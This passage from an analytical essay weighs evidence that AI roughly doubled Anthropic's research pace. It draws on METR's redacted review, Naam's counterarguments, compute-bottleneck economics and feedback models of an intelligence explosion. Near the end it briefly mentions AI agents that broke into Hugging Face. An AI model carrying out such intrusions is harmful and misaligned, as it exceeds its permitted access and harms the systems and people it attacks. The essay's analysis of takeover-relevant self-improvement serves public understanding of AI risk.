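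Unusually slow progress at Anthropic before October 2025 would also inflate the ratio, because a return to normal would look like acceleration. So would scores that understated how good its early models were. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, 1.9 would overstate the acceleration. Months earlier, Todd had noted that Anthropic used to lag on the index and might simply have caught up.

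*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that reasonable choices in analysing the benchmarks also move the estimate, from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be almost no speedup to explain. But METR's staff had reasons beyond the index to expect a figure near two, and the possible errors may not all push the estimate in the same direction. METR notes that its figure could also underestimate the near-future speedup if Anthropic automates more kinds of research.

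An index of AI capability can accelerate without AI improving itself. In the spring of 2026 Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering. People invented reasoning models, and a discovery of that size can steepen a trend for a year or two without any self-improvement loop. METR's pre-October baseline already includes some of the effect of that discovery.

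The most awkward limit is secrecy. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a sensible reason if the loop is real, but a company that wanted the public to believe in the loop would give the same reason.

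Thezvi infers that METR published only the part of its case it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreement within METR's team. The redacted evidence is a reason to trust METR's judgement somewhat more than the public data would justify, but it is not proof.

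### Reactions, and a dispute about a threshold

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible overall. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

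METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as showing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. Anthropic says in its later amended prospectus that no current model has crossed it. This disagreement fits poorly with the theory that companies exaggerate self-improvement to impress investors, since Anthropic made the weaker claim when it was weeks away from selling shares. It fits better with a company trying to avoid breaching its own safety rules, which impose new duties if there is a dramatic acceleration.

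METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in a May review. METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to show much. It also said the report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of the work. Six months later, METR thought it had found this kind of speed-up.

Many people who follow the subject were surprised, including, according to thezvi, METR's own team. He says the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection extends a rise observed over about six months for longer than the rise has lasted. It also treats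 the last tenth of the work as no harder to automate than the first, which is seldom true.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its analysis of the pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy. That report would be most useful if it gave the figures behind the 80 per cent guess, because that number matters most to Good's argument and is the hardest for outsiders to check.

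### Naam's case against the loop

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, has argued against an imminent intelligence explosion. He calculated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he has collected evidence that AI does much less in real research than its benchmark scores imply.

Yudkowsky's chain-reaction model gives one way to compare the calculation with METR's numbers. As long as *k* is below 1, the loop multiplies the progress from a company's other efforts by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). If *k* is the strength of Naam's loop, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak has a *k* of 0.1 to 0.2 and adds only 11 to 25 per cent to that progress.

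METR's central figures imply a stronger feedback loop. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.18 times its old pace without AI, instead of 1.9 times.

| Acceleration | Pace without AI's share | Implied *k* | Strengthening needed to reach *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 0.18 | 5.4 times |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

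So the bottom of METR's range agrees with Naam, but the middle doesn't. The table is rough, because it relies on the 80 per cent guess throughout and assumes that each improvement has already had its full effect on the next. If some of those effects are still to come, *k* is higher than the table shows. *k* could also change. METR thinks AI's contribution grew during the year, but a shortage of chips could reduce it. Still, in every row of the table the loop is too weak to run away by itself.

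In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam keeps his conclusion and adds newer data. He compares METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and forecasts based on them, with what OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. He finds that real work is far messier and that AI manages much shorter tasks there. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of the tasks OpenAI's systems could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than it would under either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario, so the gap between those projections and real work is widening.

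His explanation is persuasive. Benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, which filters out most of what makes real work difficult. METR accepts that there is a gap. The title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

But company logs also have a selection bias, because staff give an AI harder jobs as they come to trust it. Its success rate can therefore stay flat even as it improves. Naam also had to leave out Anthropic almost entirely because it had not released comparable data, so his evidence and METR's come from different companies.

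The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Naam measures how long AI can work successfully on real tasks, while METR measures how fast models improve. An assistant that can't be trusted to work alone for a day may still save a researcher three hours that day. OpenAI's own figures fit this pattern. In September it announced that it had an "automated research intern", but people had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's data are strong evidence against forecasts in which AI soon runs a laboratory by itself, but weaker evidence against forecasts in which the pace of research doubles while people still decide what to do.

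### Diminishing returns and scarce chips

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt an intelligence explosion because of diminishing returns. In the feedback model, diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if *r*, the returns to research, is below 1.

The data don't settle whether *r* is above or below 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it from the history of several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. Both figures are based on the work of human researchers, who are easier to count than the quality of their ideas is to measure. Using the figures to predict the future also assumes that machines will get the same returns from research effort. METR reports seeing no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but a year is a short time to detect them.

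Economists who study the question, including Cunningham and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat AI research as a form of production with two main inputs, thinking and the computing that experiments need. If AI multiplies only the thinking, how much research speeds up depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists call the *elasticity of substitution*.

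Suppose thinking and compute matter equally at the start, and AI supplies a hundred times as much thinking while the number of chips stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even an infinite amount of thinking could at most double it, because research would be held up waiting for results. Limited compute therefore puts a ceiling on the loop when the elasticity is below 1, but only slows it when the elasticity is above 1.

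Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this number in a 2025 paper, "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" They gathered figures on staff, pay and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company responded by buying far more computing per researcher, then computing can evidently substitute for researchers, but if the ratio hardly changed, the company needs both. The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of the two for the research they want to do.

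The two versions of the model gave opposite answers. In the simple version the elasticity was about 2.6, which would allow a software explosion. The second version accounted for the possibility that a useful experiment must be close in size to the largest current models. As those models grow, a given stock of chips can run fewer such experiments. This version gave an elasticity of about zero, which means that extra thinking adds almost nothing without extra compute. The result therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

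Nobody outside the companies has a good answer. AI might reduce the need for large experiments by predicting their results from small ones, which would bring reality closer to the first version. Whitfill and Wu's data set is also small, with four companies over eleven years, and it ends before AI did much of the research. It therefore doesn't cover how the companies behaved in 2026, when the doubling at Anthropic took place.

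METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It says it isn't confident, and that its understanding changed several times as more information arrived. METR ruled out an *acceleration* in the growth of training compute as the cause, but compute was still growing. Anthropic's progress therefore doesn't test the simple feedback model, where the stock of chips stays fixed and only software improves. A company could double its pace with AI's help and still slow down sharply in a year without new chips.

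Data could become scarce in a similar way. Developers can produce an almost unlimited number of mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check, and AI is good at writing them. But for messier tasks, such as judging whether a research plan is wise, someone has to carry out the plan to find out, which takes months and uses the same chips. If AI needs that kind of feedback to keep improving, the loop will run quickly through the tasks a computer can check and then slow to the pace at which plans can be tried.

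### Why a doubled pace fits both outcomes

Suppose a company's research effort already doubles every year through hiring and new chips, and an AI tool then suddenly doubles the productivity of all its research. Its software will at first improve twice as fast as before. This speedup fades because the tool arrives only once, while the stock of past research that new discoveries add to keeps growing. The pace falls to 1.33 times the old one after one year and 1.14 times after two. The company ends up a year ahead of where it would have been, without an intelligence explosion.

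AI must keep raising productivity for the pace to stay at twice the old one. In this example, its contribution must double every year, and it must grow even faster for the pace to keep increasing.

| Contribution of AI to research | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles productivity once | 2 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Doubles productivity, then doubles again each year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
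| Grows faster than that | 2 | More than 2 | Higher again |

All three rows start at 2, which is close to METR's measurement. The index is a further complication because its points are not units of research, and a line that steepens on one scale may be straight on another. It would be a mistake to predict a date by putting 1.9 into the feedback model.

The pace of progress over the next two or three generations of models would distinguish between the rows, provided staff and compute grow at about their earlier rates. If Anthropic's progress falls back towards its old trend in 2027 although better models are doing more of the research, the doubling was a temporary speed-up. A pace of 3 or 4 times the old trend, with AI's share of the gain still rising, would be what the early stages of an explosion look like, though progress might still reach a ceiling. A steady pace of 2 would be the hardest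 result to interpret, because it would require a growing contribution from AI but show no sign of runaway acceleration.

Two things could spoil the test. If the company buys far more chips at the same time, nobody can tell which input sped up progress. And if the best models get nearly everything right on the benchmarks, their scores will level off however quickly the models are improving. A fair test needs harder tasks, preferably messy ones, and outsiders who can publish what they see. METR's study could be the first in a series of measurements if Anthropic lets METR return and redacts less.

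### What matters without an explosion

The economist Noah Smith argues that very capable AI matters whether or not an explosion occurs, which makes the dispute somewhat less important. If progress at Anthropic slowed to its old pace, the company would still have its current models and would keep improving them. A system that levelled off at the ability of a good programmer, and never designed anything better than itself, could still do the work of millions of people at once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July became capable of doing so without runaway self-improvement.

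An explosion would still shorten the time people have to respond. Ten years of progress at the old pace gives them enough time to pass laws, retrain workers and repair the software that AI can attack. The same progress would take five years at a steady doubled pace, and it might take two if the pace kept rising. Smith argues that these measures are needed in every case, so governments have no reason to wait for economists to agree on the returns to research.
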